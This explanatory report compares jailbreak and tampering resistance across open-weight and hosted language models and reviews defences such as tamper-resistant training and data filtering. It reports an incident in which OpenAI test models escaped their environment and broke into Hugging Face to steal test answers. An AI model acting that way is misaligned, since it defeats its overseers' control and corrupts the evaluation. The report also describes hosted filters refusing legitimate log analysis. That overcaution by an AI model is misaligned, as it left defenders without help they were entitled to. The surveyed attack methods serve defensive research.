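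Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells access to Claude and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper rival that anyone can download. It also had to defend its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, which it made because it expected similar hacking abilities to spread to other models. Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as proof that this has happened.

Z.ai describes its safeguards differently. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company says it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Both accounts could be accurate, because Z.ai can screen and monitor requests on its own service, but people who download the weights get only the safeguards trained into the model.

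### The spread among open-weight models

Open-weight models also differ a great deal from one another. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts from a private collection, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to attack it in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. These attacks had 96 harmful aims and used five strategies, such as escalating gradually or splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo adapted its messages to the replies and also judged whether each conversation had achieved its aim.

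| Model | Developer | Success with one prompt | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 22.0% | 92.8% |

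A model's country of origin doesn't explain its ranking. The Chinese GLM-4.5-Air did better than the American Phi-4 and far better than Llama 3.3, while the French Mistral Large 2 came last. The ranking also depends on the type of attack. Gemma resisted attacks spread over a conversation better than any other model, but four of the other seven resisted single-prompt attacks better than Gemma did.

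Chang and colleagues describe conversations as two to ten times as effective as single prompts, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Some of the difference may not be due to the length of the exchange, because the two tests used different sets of requests and only the conversational attacker could learn from refusals.

Chang and colleagues tested the models through online services or local copies, without knowing in advance what guardrails were in place. They used Cisco's own security product, and their paper recommends buying protection of the kind Cisco sells. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but Cisco gains if its customers believe that open-weight models are unsafe without extra protection.

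In a 2026 pilot test, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, put requests for help with terrorism to 23 open-weight models and four hosted ones, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. It asked each question once, without a jailbreak or follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide.

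Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The organisation concluded that being open-weight or hosted did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Two of the open-weight models, altered versions without safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The ranking is only approximate, because each model gave about 90 answers on average. For a model that complied with half the requests, that sample size gives a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The test also left out jailbreaks, so a model could rank well by refusing plain requests and still comply when given a public jailbreak prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request in FAR.AI's tests, but a jailbreak from social media worked on all of them.

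Other tests found larger differences between open-weight and hosted models. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the security firm Superagent. The study used a program that adapted its attacks to each model, and found that the hosted model Claude Opus 4.8 resisted them much better than the three open-weight models.

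Hosted models' guardrails aren't all equally strong, however. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In its leaderboard tests, FAR.AI's program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why two tests of GLM-5.2 seem to disagree

Tests by the non-profit SaferAI appear to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious requests. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

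The two findings are consistent if the requests differed in kind. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 hacking requests, which stated a criminal purpose, but none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not. SaferAI's tasks were apparently closer to the ExploitBench tasks, because they measured the model's ability, and tests of ability usually describe a technical problem without giving a malicious reason for solving it.

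The publisher's model from the first section must not name the murderer in a detective novel. One reader asks for the name so that he can ruin the book for his sister. Another pastes in three chapters and asks which characters had time to reach the library. A model trained to look for bad intentions might refuse the first reader and help the second, who can then work out the murderer's name. If one tester sent only the first type of question and another sent only the second, they would report refusal rates of 100% and 0% for the same model.

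Tech Against Terrorism gave the models the same technical requests with different stated purposes. The models complied 17% of the time when the user openly wanted to cause harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. A tester could therefore more than double the success rate by changing the stated purpose, without using a jailbreak.

It is also unclear how a model should respond to requests that have both good and bad uses. A company may need someone to build a working attack to find out whether a flaw in its software is serious, and a criminal might send the same request. Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test would have stopped both, while GLM-5.2 would have helped both. A test that counts every answer as a failure gives the strictest model the best score, even if that model is useless for legitimate security work.

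### How scoring can mislead

An unreliable judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases can count useless answers as successes, as happened in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. By contrast, in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 15% of answers opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied everything the user had asked for. A judge that checked only the opening would have counted these as refusals, raising the reported refusal rate from 57% to 72%.

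Even a judge that reads the whole answer may ask the wrong question. Suppose that a jailbreak gets model A to answer eight requests out of ten, but each answer contains only a tenth of the necessary details. It gets model B to answer three out of ten, with nine tenths of the details in each. The attack success rate is 80% for A and 30% for B. The amount of help an attacker can expect per request is

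share of requests answered × share of details in each answer,

which is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B. By this measure, B is more than three times as helpful to the attacker, even though it refuses far more often.

CAISI guards against this mistake by scoring detail separately, and it found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers worse. But the score measures the share of relevant keywords in an answer, so an answer that mentions all the right things in the wrong order would still score well. The biology test likewise measured whether a model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate, so neither evaluation can show that a model's help would work.

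Filters are another source of confusion. If a model by itself answers a share m of harmful requests, and a filter blocks a share f of those answers, then

measured success rate = m × (1 − f).

Suppose a hosted model answers 80% of jailbroken requests, and its filter blocks 90% of those answers. A test of the service would then find that 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the requests get an answer. An open-weight model that answers 40% with no filter would look five times as bad, although its training to refuse is much better. The hosted service is still safer for the public, but comparing how carefully the two developers trained their models would require testing both without filters.

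DeepSeek's filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions about twentyfold without changing the model's weights. A hosted model with such a filter could therefore look far safer than R1 without one, even if both models would give unsafe answers equally often when unfiltered.

Testers must also decide whether to count harmful material in a model's reasoning when the final answer is a refusal. Some models in the prefilling study produced such material. A hosted service can hide the reasoning from its users. Ubicloud's study suggests that the open-weight models did worse than Opus 4.8 partly because of what they revealed in their reasoning. If so, part of Opus 4.8's advantage may come from what its developer shows users rather than from what the model generates.

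A general "safety score" may have little to do with jailbreaks. *A Safety Report*, which evaluates models that handle text and images, gives GPT-5.2 the highest average safe rate on standard tests, 91.59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%. Most of the models did well on tests of refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on one test, which measured social bias. A model's average could therefore be low because it relies on stereotypes rather than because it helps criminals.

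### Developers' priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences in Cisco's test mainly to each company's goals. They note that Meta describes developers as in control of adapting safety to their own products, and that Mistral states that Large 2 has no moderation mechanisms. Both companies' models did badly in multi-turn conversations. Google, whose Gemma model did best, emphasises its strict safety procedures.

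This is inferred from the companies' documents, not measured, but the documents roughly match the results. Chang and colleagues report that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, and that conversational attacks succeeded on their models 51.7% of the time on average. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports, and the average for their models was 86.2%. But Meta's Llama 3.3 is an exception, at 87.0%, and one model from each of seven companies is too little evidence to settle the matter.

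Government rules may influence these priorities. Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. A Chinese company might therefore put more effort into making its models refuse political requests than requests for software attacks. That would fit with GLM-5.2 writing such attacks, but it can't explain why GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models, whose developers face the same rules.

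Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows that a company can pursue hacking ability and safety together. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company also delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

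If Anthropic's results are right, the extra time evidently didn't make GLM-5.3 hard to jailbreak. Training the model to find flaws may even have made it more willing to do so, because that kind of training doesn't reward a model for declining. This is a guess, since the published results don't compare GLM-5.3 before and after that training.

### Model size

In Cisco's test, size could explain some of the differences that Chang and colleagues attribute to priorities. Among the four models whose names give their size, the conversational attacks succeeded 25.9%, 39.7%, 86.2% and 87.0% of the time, in order from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Gemma, the smallest, may have done well partly because it couldn't follow a long manipulation or write a convincing harmful answer. But DeepSeek V3.1 is far larger than Llama 3.3 and resisted the attacks somewhat better, so size can't be the whole explanation.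 Chang and colleagues leave the comparison of different sizes from the same family to future research, but neither the prefilling study nor the study of 21 altered models found clear signs that larger models are safer.

Size matters more for how dangerous a model becomes once its guardrails are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion weights on knowledge and skills relevant to biological, chemical and computer attacks. They define the safety gap as

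safety gap = dangerous ability without safeguards − dangerous ability with safeguards,

and found that it widens as models get larger.

The gap between a model's results with and without safeguards can be wider because the model has more dangerous abilities, not because its guardrail is weaker. Suppose a small model and a large one each complete 5% of dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. With the safeguards removed, the small model completes 10% and the large one 60%. The gap is 5 percentage points for the small model and 55 for the large one, although both guardrails worked equally well while they were in place.

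### Distillation and reasoning training

Distillation could also affect guardrails. Training a student model only on a teacher's answers to harmless questions doesn't teach it to refuse harmful ones, which is why Angell and colleagues added refusals to their training data. However, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers still refused almost every harmful request in FAR.AI's tests before the researchers retrained it, perhaps because some effects of Meta's earlier training remained.

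None of the large comparisons tested the same model before and after distillation, so they can't show whether it explains any company's results. Companies that copy a rival's abilities this way may fail to copy its guardrails, because someone who collects answers for their usefulness has reason to discard refusals, but this is still a conjecture.

The evidence about reasoning training is somewhat better. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test without filters, its reasoning model R1 gave unsafe answers far more often than V3, which was built on the same base model. Reasoning training rewards correct solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and it could weaken a model's tendency to refuse, as retraining on harmless data does. But R1 also had different safety training from V3, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

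Reasoning can also make a model safer, as it did when it helped gpt-oss-120b recover from prefilled openings. But Kimi-K2-Thinking also reasons and usually didn't recover, so a model's ability to reason doesn't reliably predict how well it will refuse.

### Safety training

The clearest evidence concerns safety training, because researchers can change it on its own. Recovery training by Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 7B far more resistant to prefilling, and Abu Shairah and colleagues made three models far more resistant to abliteration by training them on longer refusals. The models' size and design stayed the same, so the training must have caused the improvements.

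These experiments show that differences in safety training can produce large differences in guardrails. They don't show how much of the gap between, say, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss comes from safety training, because the two models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training. They also don't measure the effort behind safety training. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests, so a company could spend a lot on safety training and still get worse results than a rival that chose better examples.

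A model's test results probably also depend on which subjects the test covers. The models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. The organisation suspects that developers built the guardrails around the questions they expected people to ask. If so, the same model would look safer in a test about explosives than in one about evading the police.

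## Can guardrails be made to survive the release of the weights?

Nobody can stop a person who holds a model's weights from editing them, retraining them or choosing the first words of the model's answer. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. In practice, a guardrail survives release if removing it takes more time, skill or data than most people with bad intentions will put in.

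Researchers have tried to make guardrails harder to remove by spreading refusals through the network, by training models against simulated tampering, and by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### Refusals that are harder to cut out

Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which is why prefilling works. Qi and colleagues' recovery training taught a model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. To get past that, an attacker has to find answer openings unlike those used in the training, or change the weights.

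Refusals also tend to depend on a small part of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite research which found that a few thousand neurons (units that each calculate one number) are central to refusals. An attacker can disable those neurons by setting their weights to zero, with very little effect on the model's other abilities.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own training method, from November 2026, switches these neurons off gradually so that the model learns to refuse without them. Suppose the publisher's model from the first section, which must not name the murderer in a detective novel, relies on ten neurons to refuse. The publisher switches off the two most important ones and trains the model to refuse without them, then switches off two more, and so on. Switching off all ten at once would leave almost no refusal behavior to build on and would weaken the model at ordinary tasks, so repairing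 it would probably take more data and training.

The researchers tested this on four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Attacks rarely succeeded, even when they disabled three times as many neurons as in the original models. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also became less effective, although the training had included no examples of them. In the best case, an attack's success rate fell by 90%.

Someone who wants to undo this defence can retrain the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude retraining attacks from their study, so they don't show how long the spread-out refusals would last under retraining. Retraining takes more work than a single edit, but it can still be cheap, even for a large model.

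### Training against simulated tampering

Other defences prepare a model for retraining by imitating it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two of them. One, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), repeats these steps many times:

1. Copy the model and retrain the copy briefly on harmful answers, as an attacker would.
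2. Measure how strongly the retrained copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would refuse more often.

The quantity that TAR tries to reduce is

loss = harmfulness after the simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary abilities,

where λ sets how much the ordinary abilities count. Suppose two versions of the publisher's model both refuse to name the murderer 99% of the time. After ten steps of retraining on spoilers, version A refuses 5% of the time and version B 80%. Ordinary safety training can't distinguish A from B, because it only scores a model before an attack. TAR scores the model afterwards, so it moves the weights towards B.

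The other defence, SEAM, is meant to make retraining backfire. Gradients can show how to change a model's weights, as well as its input, to make the model better at a task. SEAM trains the model so that the weight changes that would improve its harmful answers run opposite to those that would improve its ordinary answers.

A hypothetical model with two weights gets better at spoilers if the weights move in the direction (3, 4), and better at everything else if they move in the direction (4, 3). The cosine similarity of these directions is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so someone who retrains the model on spoilers also improves its other answers. If SEAM changes the second direction to (−3, −4), the similarity becomes −1, and every step towards spoilers makes the model worse at everything else.

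An attacker can try to undo this kind of training by retraining the model for longer than the defence simulated, or in a different way. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that such defences resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Models with defences that last longer tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

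### Attacks that skip the retraining

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to retrain these models. They applied TAR and SEAM to several small models, then tried abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves training. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to requests from three published test sets. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

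| Test set | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
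| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The researchers report, in a summary that also covers other models, that the attacks raised success rates on the defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On HarmBench, however, the TAR model answered 29% of the requests without any attack, about four times as many as the ordinary version. Both defences also generally made models worse at following harmless instructions.

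The abliteration figures are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each 8B model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it. Someone who shares an altered model usually shares only one version, so the results for a single well-chosen version also matter. With SEAM, one version answered 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench requests, but only 8% of the HarmBench requests, where it took five versions to reach 90%. With TAR, one version answered 6% of the BeaverTails requests, 30% of the AdvBench requests and 40% of the HarmBench requests.

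TAR holds up much better than SEAM against a single edit. It is unclear how well TAR resists many edits, because the paper reports its success rate for all 96 versions on HarmBench as 33% in one comparison and 77% in another.

The table shows weak results for prefilling, but Kuo and colleagues tried only one general-purpose opening. FAR.AI found vague openings much less effective than specific ones, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest.

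Kuo and colleagues trace the failures to both defences' assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. The model already learned most of it in pretraining, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, adds simulated abliteration to the training and works on top of TAR or SEAM. It reduced the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. With a reduction of that size, an attack that had succeeded 73% of the time would still succeed more than half the time. An attacker can also use a kind of tampering that the training didn't simulate.

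### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary data, while others learned from data without texts on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for technical terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Any document with fewer than two of these terms passes at once, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a small language model trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, which rejects any document that scores above a threshold. A news story that mentions a pathogen once would pass the first stage. A hospital's hygiene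 guide might contain several of the terms and go to the second stage, which would ideally let it through. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

For the main part of pretraining, however, the researchers used the word list alone and deleted every document it caught, 8.4% of the total. They used the second stage for only one version of the model, in a final phase covering 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. The second stage cut the share of documents deleted in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%, so the word list must catch many harmless texts.

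The researchers tested the models on school and university subjects, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, and found that this deletion did no measurable harm to their abilities outside biology. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related biology. Some of these questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

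O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own activations when a dangerous subject comes up.

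To undo the filtering, an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. That is more work than removing a refusal, but may still be affordable. The researchers' attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used 300 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of what the model had originally learned from. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether collecting the data for such an attack would be a serious obstacle.

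A simpler way round the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

This limit is less serious because a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model's help. The model might still save time by explaining the paper or searching for others. Casper and colleagues expect a model that doesn't know a subject to search less well than an expert model, as is true of people, but they know of no direct test on large models.

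O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on false biology, in addition to the filtering. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the invented texts still familiarised them with the vocabulary.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective against very narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language, and one version was ineffective on gpt-oss.

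### Filtering hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to any good programmer. Moonshot tried to filter it out of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

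Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so the effect of the cuts can be measured. In the test, each model had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The table combines Maier's account with figures from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
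|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the new training still added 47.7 points to K3's score, compared with the 57.2 it would have added without them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

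The timing may partly explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

A more basic difficulty is that hacking is largely a skill, while the biology tests measured knowledge of facts. Even if every text about hacking were deleted from its training data, a model that can read a large program and find out why it crashes would already have much of what it needs to attack it. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 supports this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its score for exploiting them on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, a larger gain than the company had intended.

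Outside tests confirm that the released Kimi model is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By that standard the cuts may have worked, since DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. But the standard is lenient, because a criminal who downloads Kimi avoids the filters and account bans that come with a hosted model of equal skill.

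An attacker could try to recover the lost 9.5 points by retraining the model on security texts, but has little reason to when the released version already solves 81% of the tasks. Filtering therefore seems better suited to removing specialised facts that few people need than skills that every programmer uses. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need some of the same skills to find and repair flaws. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

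### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

A developer that can't make guardrails last can assume that somebody will remove them, and decide on that basis whether to release a model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on security contests for hacking.

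The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below "High" risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This kind of test avoids the main weakness of measuring refusals, because the tester has already removed the guardrails and the result doesn't depend on how good they were. Web browsing also accounted for attackers who supply information the model lacks. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results depend on the tester's methods, while an attacker can use better ones invented after the release.

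Comparing a model with those already available can also let dangerous capabilities build up gradually, a problem that applies to Moonshot's standard too. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model on some dangerous task. Each release can raise the limit for the next, so after ten releases the best model could score 30 points higher, although no single developer made much difference.

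Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with retraining attacks before release. They think standard tests are needed because researchers now measure attacks in different units, such as steps, tokens or computing power, and a defence that survives one kind of tampering may fail against another. Without standard tests, a developer can also make a model look safe by adding superficial safeguards.

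### Holding back the weights

A developer can also offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, planning to hold back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate the model. During that time, Z.ai could still have changed the model, added filters or cancelled the release of the weights.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the two-week delay before the release of the weights a temporary guardrail. It contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. The delay can help defenders, who may use the model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have it. But two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and the delay offers no protection after the weights are out.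 Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and found its safeguards easy to bypass.

How much delay makes sense depends on how dangerous the model is. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies, because in July the US and British institutes found that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best hosted models, without their safeguards, did so in an average of 20. That evidence was soon out of date, since K3's successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within months.

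Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to give people partial access to a model for longer. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own computers, so nobody could use the model without the developer. This would be slow because the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to lock a model to particular secure chips, which many smaller organisations couldn't afford. Encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's help is practical today only for models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any current chatbot has.

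### Unsolved problems and missing reports

These difficulties are among 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues listed in March 2026. The list also covers tracing a model after release. A developer could hide a watermark in the weights to identify altered copies, but ordinary changes such as compression or retraining can erase it. Working out which models on a site like Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons.

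To see what developers already do, the researchers read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. In some of those, this referred to the examples used in later safety training rather than to filtered pretraining data. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests in which the developer tampered with its own model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies.

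Developers may have taken such measures without reporting them, and Z.ai and Moonshot have since described some of theirs. But Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to invest in safeguards for open-weight models, because the work is expensive and even a successful defence withstands only a limited amount of tampering.

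## Does openness about models and jailbreaks also help defenders?

Much of the research on why models refuse used models that outsiders could download. Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to find the refusal direction, and Qi and colleagues needed them to show how shallow safety training is. Attackers can use both findings, but defenders have also used them to develop recovery training and refusals that survive abliteration better.

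Outsiders who have the weights can also test whether a defence works. For example, other researchers have broken tamper-resistant training with far less retraining than its developers said it would withstand. They could not have checked the developers' figures without the weights.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that science needs models that stay the same. Companies regularly retire old hosted models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Filters on hosted models can also interfere with harmless research, such as simulating how people behave, including the offensive things they write. But to learn how a bias in the training data ends up in a model, researchers need that data as well as the weights, and most developers of open-weight models keep it private.

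Providers also cannot change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, as AISI points out. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, while anyone running an open-weight model could keep working. Users of open-weight models can keep sensitive data on their own computers, work without an internet connection and adapt the model to a language that its developer neglected.

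### Should a guardrail depend on secrecy?

People who defend openness in security often cite a rule that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military codes in 1883. Under this rule, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. With a combination lock, for example, anyone may study the mechanism because only the combination has to stay secret, and the owner can change the combination if they think somebody has seen it.

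A downloaded model's refusals depend on weights that the attacker already holds, so the developer has no secret left to protect or replace. A hosted service can keep its weights and the details of its filters secret, and can change them after a leak. McKenzie and colleagues' advice to keep filters private relies partly on secrecy, which is a reasonable extra obstacle but risky to rely on alone.

The rule is still a useful guide to testing. Developers should measure how well a guardrail holds up against attackers who know how it works. But publishing every weakness doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Publishing software flaws works well largely because the maker can repair them. Somebody reports a flaw privately, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Even with software, attackers can sometimes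 study a patch to learn how to exploit the flaw, which endangers anyone who is slow to install it. An attacker may be running their own copy of an open-weight model and can choose not to install a repair.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's computers. The company detected the intrusion and had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first sent the log to hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' guardrails, which couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the hosted models included Claude Opus and Fable.

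The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours, when this kind of work usually takes days. The agent had encrypted many of its instructions, and Hugging Face later credited open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with helping to decipher most of them (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

The attackers turned out to be two AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse requests. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The incident therefore provides some evidence about how guardrails affect an investigation, but it isn't an example of someone jailbreaking a model to commit a crime.

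GLM-5.2 analysed the log without refusing, which a hosted model with more permissive filters could also have done. Because its weights are open, Hugging Face could also run it on its own computers, without sending the stolen passwords and other credentials in the log to another company.

The hosted models' refusals seem to have been mistakes by Anthropic's own standards. The company lists log analysis and responding to attacks among the harmless activities Fable 5's filters are not meant to block. But it deliberately sets the filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it widened this safety margin for Fable 5. The stricter filter it introduced on 1 July, just over a week before the attack began, may also have contributed to the refusals.

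OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models for defensive work. Such programmes could prevent the same problem elsewhere if defenders join before they are attacked. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready to run in-house, and says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

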